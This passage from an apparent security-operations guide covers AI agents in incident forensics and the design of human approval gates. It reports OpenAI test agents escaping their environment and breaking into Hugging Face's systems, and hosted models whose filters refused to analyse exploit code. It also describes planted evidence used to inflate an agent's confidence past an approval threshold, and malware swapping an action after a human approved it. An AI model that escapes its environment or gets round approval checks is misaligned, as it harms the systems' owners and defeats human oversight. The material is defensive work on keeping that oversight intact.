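An agent can also weaken a case by presenting an inference as an observation, even if it touches no system. Record 4502 shows that the employee's account logged in to FS-1. If the agent writes that the attacker logged in, a reader cannot tell that this is a conclusion, and the employee may have been working late. NIST asks analysts to consider every plausible explanation and accepts that sometimes they cannot draw a conclusion yet. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face marked its explanation of the attacking agents'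 motive as an inference by introducing it with "As far as we were able to infer".

### From LT-204 to a finding

In the LT-204 case, the work could go as follows:

1. The analyst adds memory capture to the scope record. The decision is hers because the laptop's memory contains the employee's passwords and messages as well as the malware.
2. The endpoint tool saves a list of running programs and open connections, isolates the laptop and then copies its memory. In this order, the SOC keeps the list of connections without leaving the attacker online while the copying runs.
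3. The endpoint tool calculates a hash of the copy and sends both to the evidence store. The store calculates the hash again, rejects the copy if the two differ, and otherwise locks it as the original.
4. The store makes a read-only working copy. The agent examines this copy through the analysis service and cannot change or delete anything in the store.
5. The agent writes its finding in a fixed form that separates observations from inferences and cites a record for each observation.
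6. Ordinary code checks that each cited record exists, that its hash still matches and that the times, names and addresses in the finding appear in it.
7. The analyst opens the cited records in the store, reads the entries around them and accepts the finding, rejects it or marks it as unresolved.

The finding might look like this:

```
finding 7, INC-117, written by the response agent

observed       A program from the email attachment was connected
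               to the attacker's server
               item E-12, process 3180; record 4411, firewall
observed       The employee's account logged in to FS-1 at 03:02
               record 4502, company directory
inferred       The attacker used the stolen account to reach FS-1
also possible  The employee logged in herself
next check     Which machine did the login come from?
```

The code in step 6 can confirm that record 4502 contains the account name and the time, but the analyst has to judge the inference. She looks up the network address in the record and finds that it belonged to LT-204 at 03:02. The employee says she was asleep, and the building's door records show that nobody was in the office with the laptop. The analyst accepts the inference and adds these checks to the finding.

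The custody entry for the memory capture then reads:

| Time | Who or what | Action on item E-12, memory of LT-204 |
|---|---|---|
| 03:31 | Endpoint tool, for the agent, with the analyst's permission | Started copying the memory |
| 03:39 | Endpoint tool | Finished copying; calculated hash 7c1e… |
| 03:40 | Evidence store | Calculated the same hash; locked the original |
| 03:42 | Evidence store | Made a read-only copy with the same hash |
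| 03:43 | Response agent, with its model version | Searched the copy for network connections |
| 04:20 | Analyst on duty | Compared finding 7 with the original; hash unchanged |

A real entry would give the full hash and the names of the people.

### Correct answers without evidence

Models can give the right answer without having the evidence for it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with saved logs of AI agents that had carried out tasks at a simulated bank. In 64 cases, a model had to find where an agent got a value, such as an account number, and which record the agent cited as the source.

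The agents had cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3". Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the set of labels the agent cited, and m(b) the record that label b stands for. The cited sources of the value are then

H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}.

The researchers first withheld the table that links labels to records (m in the formula). Without it, the correct response in 28 of the cases was that the evidence was insufficient. The other 36 cases did not need the table, for example because the agent had cited nothing.

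| Model, 28 cases | Without the table: called the evidence insufficient | Without the table: named a source anyway | Of these, guessed correctly | With the table: correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 21 | 12 | 21 |

A test that checked only whether answers were correct would have given Sonnet credit for 22 guesses. Sonnet could read the logs, and found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. It guessed because it didn't detect that a link was missing. In 11 cases the two models made the same correct but unsupported claim, so asking a second model to confirm a finding is a poor substitute for checking the record.

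A short program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with and without the table. Even with the complete table, the models got 12 to 16 of the 64 wrong. A SOC should leave this kind of check to ordinary code. It also has to save the links as the agent works. If the agent's notes cite "search result 3" and nobody recorded which log entry that was, the SOC may not be able to verify the finding later.

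Yun and colleagues also distinguish between finding nothing and having no evidence to search. In the LT-204 case, an agent might search complete firewall logs and find no large transfer from FS-1, or the logs for that hour might be missing. If the report says "no evidence of data theft" in both cases, the company could wrongly reassure employees about their payroll data.

The experiment covered 13 banking tasks in one simulated environment, and both models ran with reasoning switched off. It also tested only literal matches. Code that can check whether an address appears in a log cannot determine whether a login was malicious.

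### Protocol SIFT

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has a research project called Protocol SIFT that lets an agent do forensic work. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee describes it as the coding agent Claude Code connected to more than 200 forensic tools. He tested it with over 40 students and stresses that it is not a finished product.

In a demonstration, the agent investigated a compromised computer in 14 minutes. On one of its pages, SANS compares this with three days of human work, and on another with one day, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

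Vobbili reports in *find-evil* that Protocol SIFT invents indicators (traces of an attacker, such as a network address or a file's hash) when it skims tool output that runs to 50,000 lines. Vobbili added ordinary code that extracts the indicators from the full output, and made the agent compare its findings with that list. On a SANS practice image, the comparison led the agent to correct its mistaken conclusion that the computer had no connection to an outside control server. This is a developer's account of a competition entry, but the method is easy to copy and can catch missed indicators as well as invented ones.

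The competition, run by SANS, required agents to have read-only access to evidence and every finding to be traceable to a real artifact. One judge praised the third-placed entry because it can trace findings to the exact scripts and commands behind them. SANS reports that the fourth-placed entry achieved 98.6% recall on a 552-attack test. Recall is the share of attacks caught, so it does not measure how many findings were false.

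Few researchers measure such errors. In a review of security agents by Nie and colleagues, 11% of the papers measured a hallucination rate, and 3% measured whether the artifacts an agent produced were correct. One system had a reported hallucination rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts. That is encouraging for alert summaries, but summarizing one alert leaves much less room for error than reconstructing a whole intrusion. Even the best models made many mistakes in the tests by Jajodia and colleagues, which were closer to full investigations.

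SANS, which develops Protocol SIFT, warns that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness or for use in criminal or civil proceedings, and calls it "not admissible in court". But whether a court would accept a particular finding depends on the court's rules and the case, and NIST tells organisations to discuss such questions with legal counsel.

If the SOC expects a dispute, it can use the agent to locate relevant records and have a human examiner repeat the decisive steps with established tools. The examiner can then testify about the records without relying on the agent's account. Repeating the steps also follows the advice in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) to treat a model's output as a hypothesis, because an attacker may have planted text in the evidence.

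### Repeating an agent's analysis

A forensic tool normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same copy of the evidence, but a language model may not. Yun and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed where the provider allowed it, but note that neither setting guarantees the same output from a hosted model. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time someone questions a finding.

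For each analysis, the SOC should therefore keep:

- the model version it requested and the version the provider reported using;
- the full prompts, including the standing instructions, and the settings;
- every tool call and its result, in order and with times;
- the model's original replies, before any software shortened or reformatted them;
- the table that links the agent's citations to records.

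These files need the same protection as the evidence because the prompts contain whatever the agent read, and they should be stored in a log the agent cannot alter. They let another analyst rerun the search that returned record 4502 and see the same record, although the model may not produce the same output again. The SOC should also note which evidence was available when the agent made each claim, because a log that arrives the next day may support a claim that was only a guess at the time.

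Some findings depend on judgement, such as what a piece of malware was meant to do. Running the agent several times on the same copy of the evidence can expose doubtful findings, because its answers may differ. If the answers agree, the analyst still has to check the evidence, since every run may make the same mistake.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The largest published example of agents investigating a real intrusion is Hugging Face's response in July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that a language model sorting its alerts had helped detect the intrusion. Its analysis agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours and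 would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face did not publish a comparison with a human team. Its detailed report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July, two weeks after the last recorded action, so the "hours" probably refer to the first reconstruction and not to the complete investigation.

The later report also showed that the detection was only partly successful. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face's system connected the warning signs but did not raise the alert's priority or page the team on call. The IT company noze, however, concludes from the same report that nobody connected the signs during the attack (*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). Both agree that the alert's priority was too low. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning pages somebody within minutes, on any day of the week.

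The investigation also filled in or corrected parts of the first account:

| Subject | Disclosure of 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the attack | "Tens of thousands" of automated actions | 17,613 recovered actions |
| Duration | Spread through internal systems over a weekend | 9 to 13 July, with about two and a half days inside Hugging Face |
| Attacker's model | Unknown | OpenAI models in a cyber test |
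| Customer and partner data | Still under review | No customer or partner data affected |

Much of the record came from the attackers' own logs. Hugging Face later retrieved these from a server at another company that the attackers had used as their base, according to Hatagale. Such logs can be very detailed, but an attacker could have deleted or falsified entries, so Hugging Face needed other evidence to establish the damage. noze reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and that Hugging Face's published software still had the expected hashes.

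The agents' most useful contribution may have been decoding hidden data. The attackers had split the stolen secrets into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets eventually recovered, and missed credentials that Hugging Face needed to cancel. The model recovered the rest by working out the scheme and finding the key, which the attackers had left in their own logs. The company can check decoded credentials against the ones it issued, so these results are easier to trust than a written summary.

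It is harder to know what the agents missed. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that sent data out. If an analyst checked 100 of the 17,613 actions at random, the chance of seeing none of the 56 would be about

(1 − 56/17,613)^100 ≈ 0.73.

She would have to check more than 900 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A SOC in this position would do better to start from systems the attacker did not control, such as the firewall, and check whether the agents' timeline accounts for every large transfer.

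Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis agents, and no independent test of their accuracy appears to be public. The security news site Breached.company (2026) reports that accounts by Hugging Face, OpenAI, the software company JFrog, and METR with Redwood Research agree on the forensic facts. This agreement supports the main timeline but does not show how many false findings the agents produced before people corrected them.

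### When a hosted model refuses the evidence

Hugging Face first sent the logs to hosted commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the attack code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and they treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. The same problem occurred in the PocketAgents tests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and used a compressed version on its own servers. The company says that neither the attack data nor the credentials it contained left its environment during this analysis. The earlier requests had presumably already sent some of the material to outside providers, even though the filters blocked them.

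For a SOC, the choice affects more than refusals:

| | Hosted model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code in the evidence | The provider's filters may block it | No outside filter, though the model itself may refuse |
| Passwords and payroll data | Go to the provider | Stay in the company |
| Repeating the analysis in a year | The provider may have withdrawn the model | The SOC can keep the exact model files and their hash |
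| Preparation | A contract, and perhaps approval for restricted access | Hardware, installation and staff to maintain it |

Self-hosting is the better default for raw evidence from a serious intrusion, if the model is good enough. A SOC without the hardware could rent a private server in advance, or use software to remove passwords and personal data from extracts and send only those to a hosted model. The hosted model could still refuse, because the extracts would contain attack commands. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cyber models through restricted programmes. A SOC could apply to one before it needs access, but should still test what the filters block.

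Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", and SANS Internet Storm Center warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. A SOC can test both its main model and its backup on the logs of a closed incident. The logs should keep the original attack code, but with dummy passwords in place of the real ones. Because the analysts already know what happened, they can count invented and missed findings as well as refusals. If the SOC has to change models during a real incident, the custody record should show which model produced each finding.

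## Deciding which actions need human approval

By 4:20 a.m. the analyst has accepted the finding that the attacker used the stolen account to reach FS-1. The agent isolated LT-204 about 50 minutes earlier without asking anyone, but the SOC's rule for servers, written before the incident, bars it from isolating FS-1 until people approve.

### Before, during and after an action

With prior approval, an action waits at an approval gate until a named person approves it. With live supervision, the agent acts on its own while somebody watches and can stop it. With later review, somebody reads the record and corrects what they can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building all three into an agent's workflow.

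Live supervision works only if the action is slow enough to interrupt. Isolating LT-204 takes about a second, so an analyst can reverse it but cannot stop it. Resetting 200 passwords takes minutes, so she can halt it after the first few complaints. A SOC can also add a countdown, in which the agent announces that it will isolate a laptop in 60 seconds unless somebody objects. Because the action goes ahead if nobody responds, a countdown may suit a laptop but not FS-1.

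Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well for log searches, which do not change the systems being searched. A later review cannot undo an email sent to a business partner, but it can reveal patterns that no single approval would show, such as an agent isolating software developers' laptops far too often.

### Impact, reversibility and certainty

Impact is the harm a wrong action would cause and the number of people it would affect. Reversibility depends on time as well as on whether an undo command exists. Releasing FS-1 takes one command, but that does not reverse a payroll run that has already failed. Certainty is how strong the evidence is that the target is part of the attack.

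| Action | If it is wrong | Can the SOC undo it in time? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Little harm, if access is narrow | Nothing to undo | Later review |
| Isolate LT-204 | One employee cannot work | Usually | Act within limits, with an analyst able to release it |
| Isolate FS-1 | 140 people lose their files | Only if somebody notices quickly | Prior approval |
| Delete logs | The SOC may lose evidence for good | No | Do not give the agent the tool |

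Certainty is less reliable than impact and reversibility because the agent usually makes the estimate. Low certainty is a good reason to add an approval step, but high certainty should not remove the approval step for FS-1.

Under the Five Eyes guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The guidance lists system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need approval. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

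*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how 15 agent systems request human approval. Most request it for every command or outside call, whatever its impact. Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports a policy in which the agent escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. The operator may set the threshold, but the model supplies the confidence score, so a wrong action won't be escalated if the model scores it above the threshold.

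### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework from 2026, is a table in which security leaders record these decisions, with one row for each kind of work. It divides an agent's actions into five classes:

- Read means querying data such as logs and mailboxes.
- Write means making a change that the agent can itself undo in the same system.
- Send means communicating with anyone outside the team.
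- Spend means committing money or paid computing resources.
- Delete means removing something that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it, if at all.

Each class gets its own level of autonomy, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, advisory | The agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts |
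| L2, supervised | The agent acts after a person approves each action |
| L3, conditional | The agent acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, independent | The agent acts, and a person audits the record later |

Some actions fall into surprising classes. Ending a suspicious program on LT-204 counts as Delete because the contents of its memory are lost. Quarantining an email also counts as Delete because the email can be restored only from the quarantined copy. Isolating LT-204 and isolating FS-1 both count as Write, although the consequences are very different, so the class alone is not enough to decide who has to approve an action.

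A row for the running example might look like this, set out vertically to fit the page:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Compromised employee laptop, starting with an alert from the endpoint tool |
| Autonomy | Read L4 (search central logs); Write L3 (isolate laptops, disable ordinary accounts); Send L1 (draft a message to the employee's manager); Spend L1 (recommend hiring outside investigators); Delete L2 (quarantine emails, end programs) |
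| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | The analyst on duty approves any server isolation and each Delete action; the help desk can release a laptop |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The agent may isolate a healthy laptop; isolation ends after two hours unless an analyst renews it, and the agent can change at most four systems or accounts per incident |
| Review and expiry | Review after two wrong isolations in a quarter or a change of model; expires after three months |

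The agent in this row reads text that attackers wrote, so a planted instruction could trigger any action at L3 or L4. For such work, the framework recommends keeping high-impact actions at L2 or tightening their limits. This row applies both measures by requiring approval for servers and capping changes.

When a row expires, every permission above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. This prevents a forgotten trial permission from becoming permanent. It also means that an analyst would have to approve every log search, which could halt a night-time investigation. A SOC might reasonably exempt narrow read access from the automatic drop, or at least set a reminder well before the expiry date.

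The framework includes no measurements of whether it reduces wrong actions, and its levels have no effect until someone builds them into the gateway and the agent's permissions.

### The cost of asking

A comparison of expected costs shows why the same agent might act at once on a laptop but ask about a server. The comparison is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let

- p be the chance that the machine is compromised,
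- C the cost of isolating it if it is healthy,
- λ the loss for each minute that a real attack continues,
- t the wait for an answer, in minutes,
- e the share of wrong requests that the approver lets through.

Acting at once costs (1 − p)C on average, because the only loss comes from isolating a healthy machine. Asking first costs

pλt + (1 − p)eC.

The first term is the damage a real attacker does during the wait, and the second is the cost of the mistakes that the approver fails to catch. With p = 0.9, λ = $500, t = 15 and e = 0.2, the results are:

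| Machine | C | Act at once | Ask first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $20,000 | $2,000 | $7,150 | Act |
| Server | $500,000 | $50,000 | $16,750 | Ask |

The two choices cost the same when

C = pλt / ((1 − p)(1 − e)) = $84,375.

With the other numbers unchanged, asking for approval is worthwhile only if somebody answers within about three and a half minutes for the laptop, or within 89 minutes for the server.

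The least reliable number in the formula is p, which may be too high if it comes from the agent's own confidence. In OpenSec, roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong. With p = 0.7, acting is only slightly cheaper than asking in the laptop case, at $6,000 compared with $6,450. If p is below about 0.68, asking is cheaper even for the laptop.

An attacker can also exploit the formula. Under it, the agent should ask about the server at p = 0.9 but act without asking above about p = 0.98. An attacker who plants enough convincing evidence against a healthy server could push the agent's estimate above that threshold, removing the human check when the SOC needs it. A SOC should therefore estimate p from the agent's measured record on similar machines and require approval for critical servers regardless of the estimate.

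The formula also omits the cost of approvers refusing correct requests. Suppose they refuse a share r of correct requests, and each refusal costs a further D because the attacker stays in. Asking then costs an additional prD. If r is 5% and D is $200,000, that adds $9,000, and the break-even cost rises to $196,875. Asking is still cheaper for the server in the table, but acting without approval becomes cheaper for a machine with a C of $100,000.

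Assuming a constant loss per minute is another simplification. An intruder reading files may do little harm in 15 minutes, while ransomware can encrypt a whole file server in that time.

### How fast attackers move

Security companies publish yearly figures from the intrusions they handle. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) measure breakout time, the time from an attacker's entry to the first move to another machine. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers the time to data theft in more than 750 incidents. Sophos (2026) analysed 661 cases, and Huntress tracks how long ransomware groups take. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, including dwell time, the time an intruder is inside before being detected.

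| What the figure measures | Source | Typical time | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a second machine | CrowdStrike | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds |
| Entry to a second machine | ReliaQuest | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes |
| Entry to data theft | Palo Alto Networks | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Not given |
| Entry to data theft | ReliaQuest | Not given | 6 minutes |
| Entry to the server that manages logins | Sophos | 3.4 hours | Not given |
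| Entry to ransom | Huntress | 20 hours (average) | Not given |
| Dwell time | Sophos | 3 days (median) | Not given |
| Dwell time | Kutscher | 14 days (median) | Not given |

The 72-minute figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and is down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). ReliaQuest reported that average breakout time fell from 48 to 34 minutes. However, Huntress reported that time to ransom rose from 17 to 20 hours because attackers spent longer finding valuable data, and Mandiant reported that median dwell time rose from 11 to 14 days. Attackers are spreading faster at the start of an intrusion, but many then stay for days.

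Kutscher also reports a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-over to a second group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The hand-over is this fast because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure does not measure how long attackers take to reach a file server.

All these companies sell detection or response services, and their customers are not a random sample. Still, the figures show where a delay does the most harm. A 15-minute wait is half of CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which is measured from when the attacker enters, usually before the first alert. Fast isolation is therefore most valuable on the first laptop, where a mistake also does the least damage. Once an intruder has reached a server, a few more minutes may matter less, unless the intruder is already taking data out or encrypting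 files.

Disabling an account is sometimes a faster remedy than isolating a machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that one criminal group, in the first half of 2026, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group worked through cloud applications that share a single login, so cutting a laptop off the network would not have stopped it, but disabling the account and ending its open sessions might have.

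### Automating narrow containment

Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel argues in IT-Online that fast detection achieves little if the response waits for manual approval. He would let an agent isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds when the evidence is clear, and would reserve human approval for decisions with serious consequences. Business leaders would choose which processes can tolerate automated action, and accept that perhaps one or two per cent of the actions will be wrong and need reversing by hand.

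*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an agent should get more autonomy when its action is reversible and its work is independently checked with a measured error rate. The case is stronger when the decision cannot wait for a competent review, when delay helps the attacker, and when there are so many requests that approval would become a formality. Laptop isolation meets most of these conditions, but few SOCs are likely to have measured the error rate of the independent check. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response system with a similar split, in which a second agent must validate reversible containment and a human must approve irreversible network changes.

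ReliaQuest claims a much larger gain in speed. In its *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes*, a company executive says that AI agents contain threats in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours for manual response without automation. Because the vendor is comparing agents with teams that automate nothing, its figures don't show how much time a SOC loses when an agent investigates and an analyst only has to approve the action.

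### Keeping a person on every change

The main opposing argument is that an agent may lack context. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI company Cerebras, says in SC Media that an agent may correctly spot an anomaly without understanding what its response would disrupt. Even a sound fix often has to wait while engineers work out what depends on the system. His example is a change to a production environment, so the argument applies more to FS-1 than to LT-204.

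*SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, which looks like ransomware, and isolates it. The server was actually running an approved data migration, and isolating it takes down a service that customers use. The paper proposes limiting the agent to advice when it has no information about planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated mistakes on the same kind of system. A person who knew about the migration would have refused to approve the isolation, but an analyst on the night shift might not have known about it either.

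Canale compared the two approaches in the simulated company described earlier, using 73 attack cases from a two-day run. Under one policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under the other, a language model isolated the machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alerts it judged harmless and passed the rest to a human. A stricter version of the second policy required 95% confidence.

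| Result | Human reviews everything | Automatic at 80% confidence | Automatic at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained | 32 | 17 | Not given |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not given |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not given |
| Automatic actions a day | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrong automatic actions a day | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |

Automation was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks. Part of the drop in containment came from letting the model close alerts, which it doesn't need to do to isolate machines quickly. A security operations center could let the model isolate laptops but not close alerts, though its analysts would then have many more alerts to review.

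In the simulation, about one in eight automatic actions was wrong, including one that isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the confidence threshold only reduced this to about one in eleven. Both rates are far above the one or two per cent that Slankamenac would accept. Canale concludes that automation suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions with limited impact, within fixed controls. The simulation and the false containment rates in OpenSec suggest that a SOC should not assume its error rate is low before measuring it.

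For a SOC with such a measurement, the better policy is to automate the isolation of ordinary laptops, within caps, and require human approval for every change to a server. Requiring approval for everything would also take up analysts' time and attention, which the formula leaves out. How much the gate protects FS-1 also depends on whether tired approvers still notice mistakes.

### What an approval request should contain

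"Isolate affected server?" with a button is not enough to decide on. The request for FS-1 could look like this:

```
request 9, INC-117, sent 04:25

action       isolate FS-1 (file server) for 120 minutes
evidence     record 4502, directory: stolen account logged in, 03:02
             record 4630, firewall: FS-1 sending data to an
             unknown outside address since 04:05
agent's view The attacker is copying files from FS-1
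also possible  A backup to a new address
effect       closes 140 connections; stops tonight's payroll run
if refused   the transfer continues
way back     release FS-1 in the endpoint tool; owner tests it
answer by    04:35, then the request goes to the shift lead
approval     one use, valid for 5 minutes
```

Ordinary code should fill in as much of this as possible. The machine's type comes from the inventory, the evidence from the original records and the effect from a dry run. The agent writes only its interpretation, which is labeled separately. The "also possible" line could come from a fixed list of harmless explanations for each kind of alert, so the agent cannot leave out one that undermines its case.

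The analyst also needs options besides approving or rejecting an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that the agent framework LangChain lets a user edit an action before approving it. The analyst could shorten the isolation to 30 minutes, or block only the outside address while she checks whether the transfer is a backup. The gateway has to treat an edited request as a new one and repeat the policy check, since the original check covered different parameters.

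*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and continues with other tasks. If the approver refuses, the agent gets the reason in a structured reply. A reason such as "This is the new backup address" would help the agent far more than a bare refusal, which might lead it to ask again in different words.

### Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

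An approval protects FS-1 only if the action that runs is the one the analyst saw. If malware has taken over the agent's computer, it could show her the request for FS-1, wait for her approval and then send the endpoint tool the name of a healthy database server. The tool would take the wrong machine offline even though every check before her approval was correct.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes the same attack on agents that use a web browser. A page displays a payment to one person, and a hidden script changes the recipient after the user clicks "approve". In the paper's tests, this defeated ordinary human approval outright. The remedy is to record the recipient and amount at approval and compare them with the outgoing request just before sending it.

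Many agent frameworks lack this protection by default. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audited their approval features and could test in eight cases whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. The LangGraph and Agno frameworks run whatever arguments are in the saved session when it resumes, so anyone who can change the session can change the action. In five cases, an approval could also be used twice. For example, an analyst might approve isolating the server FS-1, then find it healthy and release it. If the agent crashed and restarted from an earlier saved state, it could reuse the old approval to isolate FS-1 again.

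None of the audited frameworks produced a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. A company might later need such a record to prove who authorised an outage. The audit covers the features as documented, and developers can add the missing checks themselves.

For FS-1, the approval could work as follows:

1. The gateway stores the exact request, with the tool, the machine's permanent identifier, the duration and the evidence, and shows the analyst that stored copy.
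2. She approves through her own login, on a computer that the agent cannot reach. The approval service signs a record that contains a fingerprint of the request, a unique number and an expiry time.
3. Before the isolation runs, the gateway repeats the policy check and confirms that nobody has cancelled the approval.
4. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored request to the endpoint tool. It ignores any arguments that the agent supplies at this stage.

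In step 4, the gateway marks the approval as used before it isolates the server, so two copies of the same request cannot both run. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses the same order, marking each approval as used before the first step that has an effect. If the gateway crashes after marking the approval but before isolating the server, an analyst has to check the state of FS-1 and perhaps approve again. That is a nuisance, but it is safer than an unexpected second isolation.

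In the same design, an approval lapses if the target, its values or the state of the system changes. A SOC has to choose which changes cancel an approval. The number of people connected to FS-1 changes every few seconds, and if each change cancelled the approval, the isolation would never run. A sensible rule might cancel the approval if the payroll run has started or the number of connections has doubled, but not for smaller changes.

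### When nobody answers

In the cases that Sophos investigated, 88% of ransomware payloads ran outside business hours, when approvers may be asleep. If approval depends on one person answering their phone, a 15-minute wait may become several hours. With the invented numbers above, asking before acting on the server costs more than acting without asking once the wait exceeds 89 minutes.

A SOC can reduce the wait by naming a deputy for each approver and paging both at once. It should test this at night, without warning, and measure how long an answer takes. The measured time is also the right value of t in the formula.

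The server's owner can also decide in advance what the agent may do if nobody answers. She might allow it to block the one outside address that is receiving data, which leaves the file server available to staff. She might also allow full isolation between midnight and 5 a.m. if no migration is planned and two independent sources show that files are being encrypted. This still follows the Five Eyes rule, because a person wrote the conditions before the incident and ordinary code checks them. Checking for planned migrations requires an up-to-date calendar of changes.

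### Two approvers

The Five Eyes guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and both human approval and agreement among the agents for high-stakes actions. It does not specifically recommend approval by two people. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they use the same model or read the same planted record.

A second human approver helps only if the two judge independently. If each approves 20% of wrong requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only 4%. In the server example, if the second approval doubles the wait to 30 minutes, the expected cost is $15,500 with two independent approvers, compared with $16,750 with one. If the second person copies the first, the cost rises to $23,500. For a system where a wrong isolation costs $5 million, two independent approvers reduce the expected cost from $106,750 to $33,500. Two-person approval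 is therefore worth the delay mainly for the few systems whose loss would stop the business. These figures leave out the added chance that a correct request is refused.

The two approvers should have different expertise. The analyst can judge whether the firewall record shows an attack, and the server's owner can judge what would stop working if FS-1 went offline. Both should receive the full request at the same time, and each should answer without seeing the other's decision. The approval service must check that the answers come from two people with separate logins. Otherwise, an attacker who has stolen the analyst's account could approve the same request twice.

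## Whether human approvers catch mistakes

The analyst can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse the request to isolate FS-1. An approval gate is in effect a detector for wrong actions, and its two error rates are those in the cost formula. The first, e, is the share of wrong requests she approves, and the second, r, is the share of right requests she refuses.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals too readily, and fatigue both raise the share of wrong requests that get through. SOCs had alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows a long run of mostly false alerts, well before they had response agents. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) records what analysts thought of the false alarms their tools produced. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same effect, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, among users of a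 coding agent who stop looking closely after clicking "approve" many times.

### Two approvers and 200 requests

Suppose a SOC's agents send 200 approval requests a day, of which 10 are wrong. The table compares an attentive approver with the same person after weeks of routine approvals. All the numbers are invented.

| | Attentive | After weeks of routine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests refused | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
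| Right requests refused | 10 of 190 | 2 of 190 |
| Share of all requests approved | 91% | 97.5% |
| Wrong actions that run in 30 days | 60 | 210 |

To a manager, the tired approver may look better because she rarely delays a correct containment action. Her mistakes would not be clear from the approval rate either, because a perfect approver and someone who refused ten of these requests at random would both approve 95% of them.

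Under the cost formula, asking the attentive approver (e = 0.2) before isolating is worthwhile when a wrong isolation costs more than $84,375. With the tired approver (e = 0.7), that threshold rises to $225,000.

### Security analysts and wrong AI verdicts

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft (Bono 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), in which 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's phishing agent, while a control group of 52 worked without them. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

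The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. In each queue he reversed the agent's verdict on one malicious email and one harmless one, and attached to each reversed verdict a justification that did not obviously conflict with the email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |
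| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed the attack almost three times as often as the control group. This is automation bias, although the analysts had reason to rely on the agent. Bono had correctly told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and its correct verdicts helped them avoid many false accusations.

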